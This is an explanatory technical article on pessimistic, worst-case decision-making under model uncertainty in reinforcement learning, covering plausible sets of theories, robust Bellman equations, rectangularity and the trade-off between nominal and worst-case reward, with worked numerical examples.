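# Pessimism under model uncertainty in reinforcement learning

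## What does it mean to act on the worst plausible theory?

Pessimism under model uncertainty is a way of choosing actions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts) learns from rewards what to do. The agent rarely knows how its world works. Several theories usually fit everything it has observed but disagree about what an untried action would lead to. A pessimistic agent scores each course of action by its expected reward under whichever of these theories is worst for that course, then takes the course with the highest score. This usually lowers its average reward somewhat but sets a minimum on the reward it can expect.

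Most of the mathematics uses a model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history and may involve randomness. Since rewards can continue forever, most authors discount them, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines ordinary planning as finding the policy with the highest value when the planner knows all the transition probabilities.

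A learning agent does not know them. It has theories, also called world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after every action. A theory can be an MDP with particular numbers filled in, or something much broader. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) let a theory's predictions depend on everything that has happened so far, because an agent in a complex world hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Their Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each theory before any data come in. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory gave to the observation, then rescales so that the total is 1, which gives the posterior. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true theory is among the agent's theories from the start, an assumption called realizability.

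### One decision, three rules

Suppose an agent has three theories left, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and must choose among three actions. The table shows each action's value under each theory, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score under three decision rules. Bold marks the best action under each rule.

| Action | Theory 1 (0.5) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Theory 3 (0.2) | Likeliest theory | Average | Worst case |
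|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | **1.0** | 0.56 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.63** | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

Let V(π, ν) stand for the value of policy π if theory ν is true, and w(ν) for the posterior probability of ν. In this example a policy is just a choice of A, B or C. An agent that trusts the likeliest theory, ν̂, looks for

max over π of V(π, ν̂)

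and takes A, although ν̂ has an even chance of being false and A is worth little or nothing if it is. An agent that averages looks for

max over π of Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all theories

and takes B, whose score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.63. The pessimistic agent looks for

max over π of min over ν in M of V(π, ν)

where M is the plausible set, the theories that the agent keeps because they fit the data well enough. Here M holds all three, and the agent takes C. The minimum for a given policy is its pessimistic value, and the policy with the highest pessimistic value is the maximin policy.

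The posterior probabilities affect the pessimistic formula only by determining which theories get into M. Theory 3 has a probability of 0.2, but once it is in M, it rules out A and B just as it would with a probability of 0.9. Without Theory 3, the pessimistic values are 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, so the agent switches to B. If Theory 2 is removed too, the agent goes back to trusting the most likely theory. The agent's choice therefore depends heavily on how it draws the set, and "pessimistic" describes a range of agents, some of them barely cautious.

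People often picture the pessimistic rule as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and then an adversary, often called Nature in the literature, picks the theory in M under which that policy does worst. The order matters because the worst theory for one policy can be harmless for another. The adversary is just a way of reading the formula, and the rule doesn't assume that the world actually works against the agent.

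If the true theory is in M, the maximin policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any member. Grand-Clément sets a probabilistic version as an exercise: if a method of constructing M from random data includes the true theory 95% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the maximin policy is worth at least what the agent calculated. Planning on a nominal model, the single best estimate of the world, gives no such guarantee. A policy's value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the estimate may do badly under probabilities quite close to it.

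The table also shows the downside of pessimism. If Theory 1 is true, an agent that chose C gets 0.5 less than one that chose A. This shortfall from the best policy under the true theory is the agent's regret.

A table of one-off choices leaves out an agent's ability to react to what it observes. In a small example from Grand-Clément, one action leads from the starting state to a good state with reward 1, and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. Either way, the agent then returns to the start. The two theories differ only on which action leads to the good state. An agent that always takes the same action gets no reward in the worst case. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin every time, which has a value of ½ · γ/(1 − γ²) under either theory. With memory, it can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and take the right action from then on, for a value of γ(½ +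 γ²/(1 − γ²)). With γ = 0.9, this is about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin every time and 4.74 for an agent that knew the correct theory from the start. So a pessimistic agent can still choose to learn, at least where, as here, a wrong first guess loses only one reward.

### A bad theory is different from bad luck

The floor set by the worst plausible theory applies to expected reward. Any single run can still turn out worse, because even an agent that knows the true theory faces chance. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) use the standard terms "epistemic uncertainty" for ignorance about which theory is true and "aleatoric uncertainty" for the chance that remains within a theory. Data reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A thousand tosses can convince an agent that a coin is fair, but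 they won't help it predict the next toss. Curi and colleagues criticize most algorithms for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty when learning a model but ignoring the difference when choosing a policy.

*Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) argues that expected value can mislead and proposes judging a policy by its worst possible outcome instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces Heger's example, which has three states and two policies. One policy is a gamble with an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst outcome of 44 + 2γ. The other always returns 310 + 2γ. The gamble's expected return is higher by 1, but its worst outcome is lower by 266, and many people would surely give up one point of expected return to avoid that risk.

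An agent that is pessimistic about theories would take the gamble in Heger's illustration. The illustration specifies the probability of every transition, so the plausible set contains only one theory. The worst plausible theory is therefore the only one, and the agent maximizes expected return under it.

An agent can also be cautious about which theory is true without being cautious about luck. Suppose that action C in the table is a bet on a fair coin, which pays 1 or 0, and that all three theories agree on this. Its pessimistic value is still 0.5, and the agent still takes it. Judged by its worst outcome, C would score 0. García and Fernández write out both criteria, which differ in what the minimum is taken over. Heger's version takes it over the trajectories that a policy might produce, so it doesn't average over luck. The version for unknown models takes it over the possible transition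 probabilities and still averages over luck within each model.

I would be wrong to treat this as a technicality, because worst outcomes make a much harsher standard.

 

Heger's learning algorithm, Q̂-learning, keeps the lowest return estimate it has seen for each state and action, so its estimates can fall but never rise, and a single unlucky accident can lower them permanently. García and Fernández report an early test by Gaskett (2003) in a simulated world with a cliff and random slips, where this degree of pessimism did more harm than good. The agent learned to jump off the cliff immediately, because in the worst outcome it would fall anyway and each step before the fall only lowered its return. An agent that takes its minimum over theories instead has no reason to jump if slips are rare under every theory it considers plausible. It could still jump if its plausible set included a theory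 under which every walk along the edge ends in a fall. Later research has largely left unknown probabilities to a separate field, robust planning, which has been active since the mid-2000s and still averages over chance outcomes.

The two kinds of caution are mathematically linked. García and Fernández cite proofs from 2012 that maximizing the expected exponential utility of the return, a risk-averse measure, is equivalent to solving a worst-case problem over transition probabilities. An agent that is sure of its theory but averse to bad luck can therefore behave exactly as if it doubted the theory. But *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of risk assume a known model, which is often unavailable in practice. If an agent is meant to guard against both bad luck and a wrong model, its designer has to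 specify separately how it treats each.

### The mirror image of optimism

For an agent that wants to learn quickly, the best-known advice is the opposite of pessimism. "Optimism in the face of uncertainty" tells the agent to act on the best plausible theory:

max over π of max over ν in M of V(π, ν)

In the table an optimist takes A, which might be worth 1.0. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the principle of optimism began as an ad hoc technique in the early 1990s. Strong theorems now support it. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) analyzes UCRL2, an algorithm that counts what has followed each action in each state, estimates rewards and transition probabilities from the counts, and builds a confidence region around the estimates that contains the true MDP with high probability. The algorithm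 picks the MDP in the region that allows the highest average reward per step, without discounting, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recomputes everything once it has used some action in some state as often in the current round as in all earlier rounds together.

This works because actions that the agent has rarely tried have wide confidence regions, so their best case is high and the agent tries them. Either they turn out to be good, or their confidence regions shrink and the optimism goes away. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of two actions whose estimated values are close. The agent has tried the one with the higher estimate many times and the other hardly ever, so the other may well have the better chance of being the best.

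Pessimism reverses this loop. A wide region means a low worst case, so the agent stays away and the region stays wide. In the table's example, the agent can get stuck permanently. If C's rewards have the same distribution under all three theories, observing them can't help the agent tell the theories apart, so the posterior never changes and the agent keeps choosing C. Even if Theory 1 is true, the agent will never find out that A was worth twice as much.

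That case for optimism is mostly decisive if the agent can recover from its mistakes, as the theorems assume. The regret bound for UCRL2 grows slowly, with the square root of the number of steps, but it is also proportional to what Jaksch and colleagues call the diameter. This is the average time the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Exploration can lead the agent into bad states, and the diameter limits how long it needs, on average, to get out. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on the diameter. If there is a state with no way back, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. An optimistic agent will try a maneuver to find out whether it causes a crash. *Robust Exploration with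 Tight Bayesian Plausibility Sets* (2019) makes the milder point that even when mistakes are survivable, what an agent learns from a bad situation may not justify getting into it.

Optimism and pessimism are formally so close that the pessimistic agent grew out of an optimistic one. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, built optimistic agents that, given any finite class of environments, act optimally in the long run. Cohen and Hutter credit a later version of this agent as their direct inspiration. They replaced its maximum over theories with a minimum and drew the set of theories from the posterior. Since the new agent would not explore on its own, they gave it a mentor, a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent when asked.

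### Where the idea came from

Control engineers have long planned for errors in their models, and Heger brought worst-case thinking into reinforcement learning when, by Heger's account, most researchers there had paid no attention to risk. Planning against a set of possible transition probabilities is older. Grand-Clément traces it to 1973, though the work that Cohen and Hutter regard as closest to their own, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, dates from 2005. Another line of research starts from a fixed batch of data, so the agent cannot try an uncertain action and learn from the result, as an optimistic agent would. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues looked for the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return over every world compatible with a given sample of trajectories. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline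 RL?* (2020) examines how well such caution works with fixed data. Cohen and Hutter came to pessimism from AI safety. If designers could list every bad outcome, they could program an agent to avoid them, but nobody can write that list for a complex world. In their view, robust planning did not solve this problem, because it assumes that the agent already knows the approximate transition probabilities everywhere, and to know them the agent would first have had to observe every failure it is supposed to avoid.

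## How is the set of plausible theories drawn, and how is the worst one found?

Some agents rank whole theories by posterior probability and keep the highest-ranked ones. The resulting set closely matches the agent's own beliefs but is hard to compute in any world of realistic size. Most robust planners instead estimate a single nominal model and keep every theory that is close to it. This makes the worst case quick to find, but the set often includes implausible theories.

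### Keeping the most probable theories

Cohen and Hutter number the theories ν¹, ν², ν³ and so on, from the highest posterior probability to the lowest. Their agent works down the list until the theories it has taken hold more than a share β of the posterior:

M = {ν¹, …, νᵏ}, with the smallest k for which w(ν¹) + … + w(νᵏ) > β

β lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a higher β means more pessimism. An agent with β = 0.95 believes there is less than a 5% chance that it has left out the truth. The set is finite even if the agent started with infinitely many theories, because their probabilities add up to 1. The agent redraws it after every observation.

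Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare each theory with the ones ranked above it. A theory νⁿ stays in the set if it holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all likelier theories:

w(νⁿ) ≥ α · [w(ν¹) + … + w(νⁿ)]

Here a lower α means more pessimism. In the earlier three-theory example, Theory 2's share is 0.3 out of a combined 0.8, or 0.375, and Theory 3's is 0.2 out of 1.0, or 0.2. The table shows how each rule affects the choice among actions A, B and C.

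| Theories kept | β | α | Worst case of A, B, C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | A |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 | B |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | C |

The choice changes in jumps. Raising β from 0.79 to 0.8 replaces B with C, and raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing.

Both rules keep the most probable theories without skipping any in the ranking, so at any one moment some β would give the same set as a given α. But the rules behave very differently when many theories have similar probabilities. If a thousand theories each have a probability of 0.001, an agent with β = 0.9 keeps 901 of them. With α = 0.1 it keeps ten, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which ten. The α-set is always small because each added theory multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. If the likeliest theory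 has half the posterior and α is 0.1, the set has at most seven members. To be confident of never excluding the true theory, a designer therefore needs a very low α. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee requires α to be below the true theory's prior probability times the tolerated chance of failure. For a prior of 0.001 and a 5% chance of failure, that limit is 0.00005.

With a short list of theories, finding the worst one for a given policy is easy in principle. Getting the list and searching for the best policy take more computation. Cohen and Hutter allow such general theories that they cannot promise a practical way to compute the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the α-set is much harder than approximating the posterior itself.

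Cohen and Hutter simplify the search by considering only deterministic policies, arguing that one of these is always optimal. That is true when the agent plans with a single theory, but with several, a deterministic policy can have a lower worst-case value than a randomized one. In the earlier example of the good and bad states, an agent that tossed a coin once and remembered the result got about 4.29. A deterministic agent with the same memory has to commit to a first action that is wrong under one of the two theories, and it gets about 3.84 in the worst case.

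### Drawing a region around one estimate

The alternative starts from a nominal model, which gives an estimated distribution p̂ over next states for each state and action. The plausible set contains every distribution p within some distance of p̂, and the designer chooses how to measure that distance.

Suppose an action leads to one of three successor states, worth 10, 5 and 0, where a successor's worth is the reward for reaching it plus the discounted value from there on. The nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Consider a rival theory that gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The *total variation distance* between the two is

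½ · Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|

which here is 0.1. It equals the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any event. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

Σ p(s′) · ln [p(s′) / p̂(s′)]

is about 0.047. It measures how much better, on average, p would predict each observation than p̂ does if p were true. The *Wasserstein distance* depends on where the states are. It is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other when moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance it travels. Here it is 0.1 times the distance between the best and worst successors.

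These choices allow different kinds of surprise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p̂, so a ball of any radius excludes events that are impossible under the nominal model. That is a serious limitation for an agent meant to guard against things its designers did not foresee. Total variation has the opposite problem, since it counts a robot slipping sideways by one square the same as the robot jumping across the room. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) excludes such jumps by hand, requiring every theory in the set to give the forbidden transitions zero probability. Wasserstein balls restrict long jumps more than short ones, but only if the designer can supply a sensible distance between states.

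The size of the ball should depend on the data. A common choice lets the radius for each action in each state shrink with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it there, so four times the data halve the radius. A more careful statistician would draw one confidence region for the whole model, by keeping every theory whose likelihood is not too far below that of the best-fitting one:

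ln L(P) ≥ ln L(P̂) − c

where L is the probability that a theory gives to all the data and c sets the confidence level. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, point out that this inequality ties all the transition probabilities together. A theory that fits the data badly in one state has to make up for it by fitting well elsewhere. This is statistically sensible, because the estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong everywhere at once, but it makes planning much harder.

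A designer can also list the theories directly. *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) attaches a short list of candidate next-state distributions to each action in each state. The candidates might come from several estimation methods, from stress scenarios or from experts, and the method needs only a simulator for each. Sester and Decker object that a ball includes many distributions nobody intended, and their example is a coin that is either fair or moderately biased. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.6, someone who bets on heads has a worst case of 0.5, but a ball of radius 0.1 around the fair coin also contains 0.4, which lowers the worst case. Sester and Decker instead attribute the excess caution to the distributions between the two candidates, but those cannot lower the worst case in their setting. Their adversary picks from the list afresh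 at every step, and an expected value under a mixture of two candidates always lies between the values under the two.

### The robust Bellman equation

A ball contains infinitely many theories, so they can't be checked individually. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that for suitable sets the worst case can be found one step at a time. Their model, the robust Markov decision process (MDP), is an ordinary MDP except that the transition probabilities can be anything in a given set.

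Ordinary planning relies on the Bellman equation, which says that a state is worth what the best action brings on average, counting both the next reward and the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p̂(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where p̂ is the nominal distribution for action a in state s. The robust version puts a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

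where P(s, a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions for action a in state s.

For a fixed policy, let U(s) be the lowest value that any theory in the set gives it from state s. The value from s is an average over successors, and since probabilities are never negative, lowering a successor's value can never raise that average. If a theory's distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict its distribution for any other, a single theory can give every successor its lowest value U(s′) at the same time. The adversary then only has to find the distributions in P(s, a) with the lowest average at s. So U(s) satisfies an equation like the one above, with the policy's action probabilities in place of the maximum. The agent can improve the policy state by state, by picking the action with the highest worst-case value.

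The equation has V on both sides, but a planner can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one application, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot widen the gap. Each sweep through the states therefore multiplies the error by at most γ. When γ is 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 sweeps.

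With a total variation ball, the inner minimum takes very little computation. In the example, the nominal value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.5. If the adversary may move 0.1 of probability, it lowers the value most by moving that probability from the best successor to the worst. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value falls to 6.5. A Kullback–Leibler ball just large enough to contain that theory also contains a slightly worse one, with a value of about 6.42, because it allows a smoother shift from good outcomes toward bad ones.

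A loss of 1 in 7.5 compounds because it recurs at every step. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step and, under the nominal model, breaks down for good with probability 0.1 after each step. If the adversary again moves 0.1 of probability, the machine breaks with probability 0.2. Its chance of surviving one step falls by about a ninth, from 0.9 to 0.8, while its chance of surviving ten steps falls from 35% to 11%. With γ = 0.9, the machine's value drops from 5.26 to 3.57, a loss of 32%. With γ = 0.99, it drops from 9.17 to 4.81, a loss of 48%. A radius that seems modest for one step can therefore be extremely cautious for an agent that plans far ahead.

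### The worst case as a penalty

The loss of 1 in the example can also be worked out without looking for the worst distribution. It equals the amount of probability that may move times the gap between the best and worst successors, or 0.1 × 10. Kumar, Levy and colleagues prove a general version for balls defined by a norm, a measure of the size of the change in the probabilities. A robust Bellman step then equals an ordinary step on the nominal model with a penalty subtracted:

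V(s) = max over a of [r̂(s, a) − e(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) − λ(s, a) · κ(V)]

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, which in this version does not depend on the next state, and e is how much lower the true reward might be. λ is γ times the radius of the ball, and κ(V) measures how much values differ between states. If the norm adds up the absolute changes in probability, κ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. In the example, moving 0.1 of probability from one successor to another changes two probabilities by 0.1 each, so the radius is 0.2 and the penalty is again 0.2 × 5 = 1.

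Regularization, a standard practice in machine learning, means subtracting a term to discourage extreme solutions. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, showed that many agents trained this way are already pessimistic in a limited sense. Regularizing the policy, for instance by rewarding randomness in its actions, is equivalent to planning for the worst within a set of possible reward functions. Doubt about transitions requires a second penalty, which depends on the value function. In their version, this penalty grew with the size of the values. Kumar, Levy and colleagues traced this to the set of theories, which included some whose probabilities did not add up to 1. With those excluded, the penalty depends only on differences between values, so adding the same constant to every reward no longer changes it.

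The shortcut saves a lot of computation. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) compares how much computation it takes to improve a policy once. With S states and A actions, the amount grows as S²A for an ordinary MDP and, ignoring logarithmic factors, for norm balls too. It grows as S⁴A for a general convex set with separate choices for each state and action, so with 100 states the general method needs about 10,000 times as much computation.

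The penalty can be badly wrong, though. κ(V) runs over all states, so unless someone has excluded forbidden transitions, a disastrous state lowers the value of acting in the current state even if the agent cannot reach it from there. If the best successor has a nominal probability of only 0.05, taking 0.1 away from it leaves a negative probability. The exact result assumes radii small enough to prevent this, but Kumar, Derman and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners usually ignore the condition, and that the resulting balls may contain absurd models and make policies needlessly cautious. They also show that the worst theory shifts probability from high-value to low-value states in the same pattern whatever state the agent is in, and that only the size of the shift varies. Few real modeling errors would follow the same pattern in every state.

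### A headwind in both directions

The derivation of the robust Bellman equation assumed that a theory's probabilities for one state do not restrict its probabilities for another. A set of theories with this property is called rectangular because it contains every combination of its parts, just as a rectangle contains every combination of horizontal and vertical coordinates within its limits. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the strictest form, (s, a)-rectangularity, as an adversary that chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. A weaker form, s-rectangularity, requires only that the choices for different states be separate, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state can still be linked.

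A rectangular set rarely matches the real uncertainty. Suppose a delivery robot travels out along a straight road and back. The wind blows along the road in the same direction all day, but the robot has no information about which direction. The trip earns a reward of 10, minus 1 for each leg into the wind. Exactly one leg is into the wind under either theory, so the trip is always worth 9. A rectangular set allows every combination of wind directions on the two legs, including a headwind on both, so the planner values the trip at 8. If a sheltered route always earns 8.5, the robot takes it and is certain to lose 0.5, to guard against a headwind on both legs, which cannot happen.

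The number of such imaginary worlds grows quickly. If an agent has three complete theories of a world with ten states and two actions in each, the smallest (s, a)-rectangular set that contains them has up to 3²⁰ members, about 3.5 billion. Splitting up the theories can also discard what the agent knows. In the example of the good and bad states, both theories agree that one of the two actions leads to the good state, but disagree about which one. An (s, a)-rectangular set also includes a world where both actions lead to the bad state, so the pessimistic value of every policy drops to zero. An s-rectangular set keeps the link between the two actions because they start from the same state, and tossing a coin at every visit still has a pessimistic value of 2.37.

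Randomizing helps with s-rectangular sets more generally, because the adversary has to choose a theory for the state before the action is drawn. Kumar, Levy and colleagues find that for s-rectangular balls the penalty is multiplied by a norm of the action probabilities. With the Euclidean norm, this factor is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for an even split between two. The best policy mixes the actions whose nominal values are above a threshold and never uses the rest. With an (s, a)-rectangular ball, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, so randomizing gains nothing.

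### Planning without rectangularity

The obvious remedy is to keep the links between states, but this makes the problem much harder. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), who introduced s-rectangular sets, showed that for general sets, even finding the worst theory for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. This is true even of convex sets, where every mixture of two members is also a member. The best policy may also need a memory of the past.

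A planner can still run the robust Bellman equation on a linked set. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that the result is the worst case over the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. Since a larger set cannot have a higher minimum, the agent still gets a valid lower bound on its expected reward, but the bound can be too low, as with the robot's 8 instead of 9.

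The robust Bellman equation, a form of dynamic programming, finds the worst distribution in each state separately, so its answer is the true worst case only if one theory in the set is the worst in every state at once. Among closed, bounded and convex sets, only rectangular ones guarantee this, and so allow dynamic programming, for every possible reward function, because the set has to contain every combination of its most extreme choices. Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes present this as the precise sense in which rectangularity is necessary, and describe continuing to look for exceptions as hopeless.

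Factor-based models, also called r-rectangular, were a well-known apparent exception. In these models, every transition is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, called factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. This suits problems such as medical screening, where a few common causes affect many transitions. Researchers introduced factor models to avoid the excess caution of rectangular sets, and dynamic programming solves them as long as the reward does not depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that under this condition the worst case is the same as for the rectangular set. The value of each possible next state is then the same whichever state the transition starts from, so the version of a factor that is worst for one state is worst for all, and sharing factors does not constrain the adversary. If the reward does depend on the next state,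 sharing factors can matter, but dynamic programming is no longer exact and the best policy may change over time.

Other structures do constrain the adversary. The "lightning does not strike twice" model lets the world depart from the nominal model only a limited number of times. In a k-rectangular set, once some of the transition probabilities are known, those in the remaining states can take at most k different values. The agent can then plan over a fixed number of steps by adding to the state a record of what the transitions have revealed so far. Wang and Si credit Navdeep Kumar and others with a recent, tractable family of sets that place a single limit on the error across the whole model. When the limit is on the sum of absolute changes, finding the worst case of a policy takes polynomial time. Such a limit suits an estimate that may be wrong somewhere but probably not everywhere.

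### Whether the plan can count on learning

A less visible drawback of rectangular planning is that it ignores the value of what an action would reveal. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that with a closed and bounded convex rectangular set, the agent's best worst case is the same whether the adversary has to pick one theory forever or may pick a new one at every step. The agent can then do as well with a policy that uses only the current state as with one that also uses the past, because past observations teach it nothing useful if the world's laws may change at every step. The agent can still redraw its set as data come in, but planning does not account for those future updates.

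In the example of the good and bad states, memory helped because the set held just two theories. Making the set convex adds every theory in between, including one in which both actions lead to either state with equal probability. Under that theory there is nothing to learn and every policy has a value of 2.37, so memory no longer gives an advantage. A designer who makes the set convex for mathematical convenience may therefore remove the agent's reason to find out which of the two original theories is true.

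Wang and Si get a very different result by keeping the theory fixed and judging the agent by its average reward per step over an unlimited time. They assume that under every theory in the set the agent can recover from its mistakes, which roughly means it can always get back to any state it might want to return to. The set can otherwise have any shape. They prove that any policy whose regret grows more slowly than time, at a rate that holds across the whole set, is a maximin policy. Such a policy eventually earns the best possible average under whichever theory is true, including the theory whose best possible average is lowest, and no policy can do better under that theory. Learning algorithms such as UCRL2, the optimistic method described earlier, have regret of this kind, so an optimistic algorithm can fully satisfy the maximin criterion in the very long run, provided that no mistake is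 permanent. Without an assumption of this kind the result can fail, and Wang and Si construct a set for which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time.

An average over unlimited time also ignores any finite loss, however large. Algorithms that never stop exploring fall further and further behind the total they would have from earning the worst-case average at every step. Wang and Si therefore combine the two attitudes. Their agent begins each stage with the best policy for the worst theory and tests statistically whether its observations fit that theory. If the test rejects the theory, the agent switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. The stages get longer and false alarms rarer, and the agent's expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

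## How much expected reward does worst-case planning give up?

Wang and Si measure their agent's shortfall against the best achievable worst-case average reward, which may be far below what a less cautious agent would earn. How much reward pessimism gives up depends, for example, on whether that less cautious agent plans for the most likely theory, averages over all the theories, or is given the true one.

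In the three-theory example, the pessimistic agent takes action C, which is worth 0.5 under every theory. The table shows how much expected reward this choice gives up under each comparison.

| Measure of cost | Best action by that measure | Cost of choosing C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the likeliest theory | A, worth 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Loss in posterior average | B, worth 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Regret if Theory 1 is true | A, worth 1.0 | 0.5 |
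| Regret if Theory 2 is true | B, worth 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Regret if Theory 3 is true | C, worth 0.5 | 0 |

The loss under the most likely theory is easy to report because a robust planner already has a nominal model. Here it overstates the loss, since Theory 1 has only a 50% chance of being true. The loss averaged over the posterior is how much reward the agent expects to give up through pessimism, given its own beliefs. Regret is the reward the agent actually loses, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the true theory.

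The agent can still calculate its expected regret, which for C is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.31. For B it is 0.18, the lowest of any action. So 0.18 of C's expected regret comes from not knowing which theory is true, and only the remaining 0.13 comes from pessimism.

Pessimism also does not necessarily minimize the largest possible regret, since C can fall 0.5 short of the best action and B at most 0.4.

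### The frontier between nominal and worst-case reward

An agent doesn't have to choose between ignoring the worst case and caring about nothing else. In 2006, Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed scoring each policy by a weighted sum of the two:

ω · V(π, ν̂) + (1 − ω) · min over ν in M of V(π, ν)

Here ν̂ is the nominal model and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. At ω = 0 the agent is fully pessimistic, and at ω = 1 it trusts the nominal model. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy improves one of the two values without lowering the other, and the efficient policies form the frontier. When only the rewards are uncertain, every efficient policy maximizes the weighted sum for some ω. A planner can therefore trace the frontier by varying ω and let whoever bears the consequences choose a policy.

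In the three-theory example, with Theory 1 as the nominal model, A scores ω, B scores 0.1 + 0.7ω and C always scores 0.5. The agent takes C when ω is below 0.5 and A when it is above. It never takes B, although B has the best posterior average. Taking A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise gives the same nominal value as B (0.8) and a better worst case (0.2 instead of 0.1). B scores poorly because the score doesn't count how well it does under Theory 2. If the posterior average replaces the nominal value, the agent takes B once ω exceeds about 0.75.

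Xu and Mannor show how to find the whole frontier in one pass when only the rewards are uncertain. Their method uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. These counts don't depend on the rewards, so a policy has the same counts under every theory. Its nominal value is the sum of the counts times the nominal rewards, and its worst-case value is the lowest such sum over the plausible rewards. If linear inequalities describe the plausible rewards in each state, the whole problem can be written as a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity within linear limits.

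Such a program always has a solution at a corner of the region the limits allow. The algorithm starts at the best corner for ω = 0 and raises ω until a neighboring corner becomes better. It then moves there and continues until ω = 1. Between moves, the best score changes linearly with ω. The number of corners can grow exponentially in theory, but the method usually works well in practice.

In one example, a machine wears out, and at each stage an operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps it running at an uncertain cost. The policy optimal for the nominal costs has an expected total cost of 16.79 under those costs and 29.28 in the worst case. For the fully pessimistic policy, the corresponding figures are 18.76 and 25.68. Full pessimism thus raises the nominal cost by about 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%. Many policies on the frontier fall between these two.

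Xu and Mannor then simulated each policy on the frontier 300 times, drawing the running costs uniformly from their plausible ranges, so the nominal costs were correct on average. Policies near the nominal end had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that weight large overruns heavily.

#### Why a compromise can need memory

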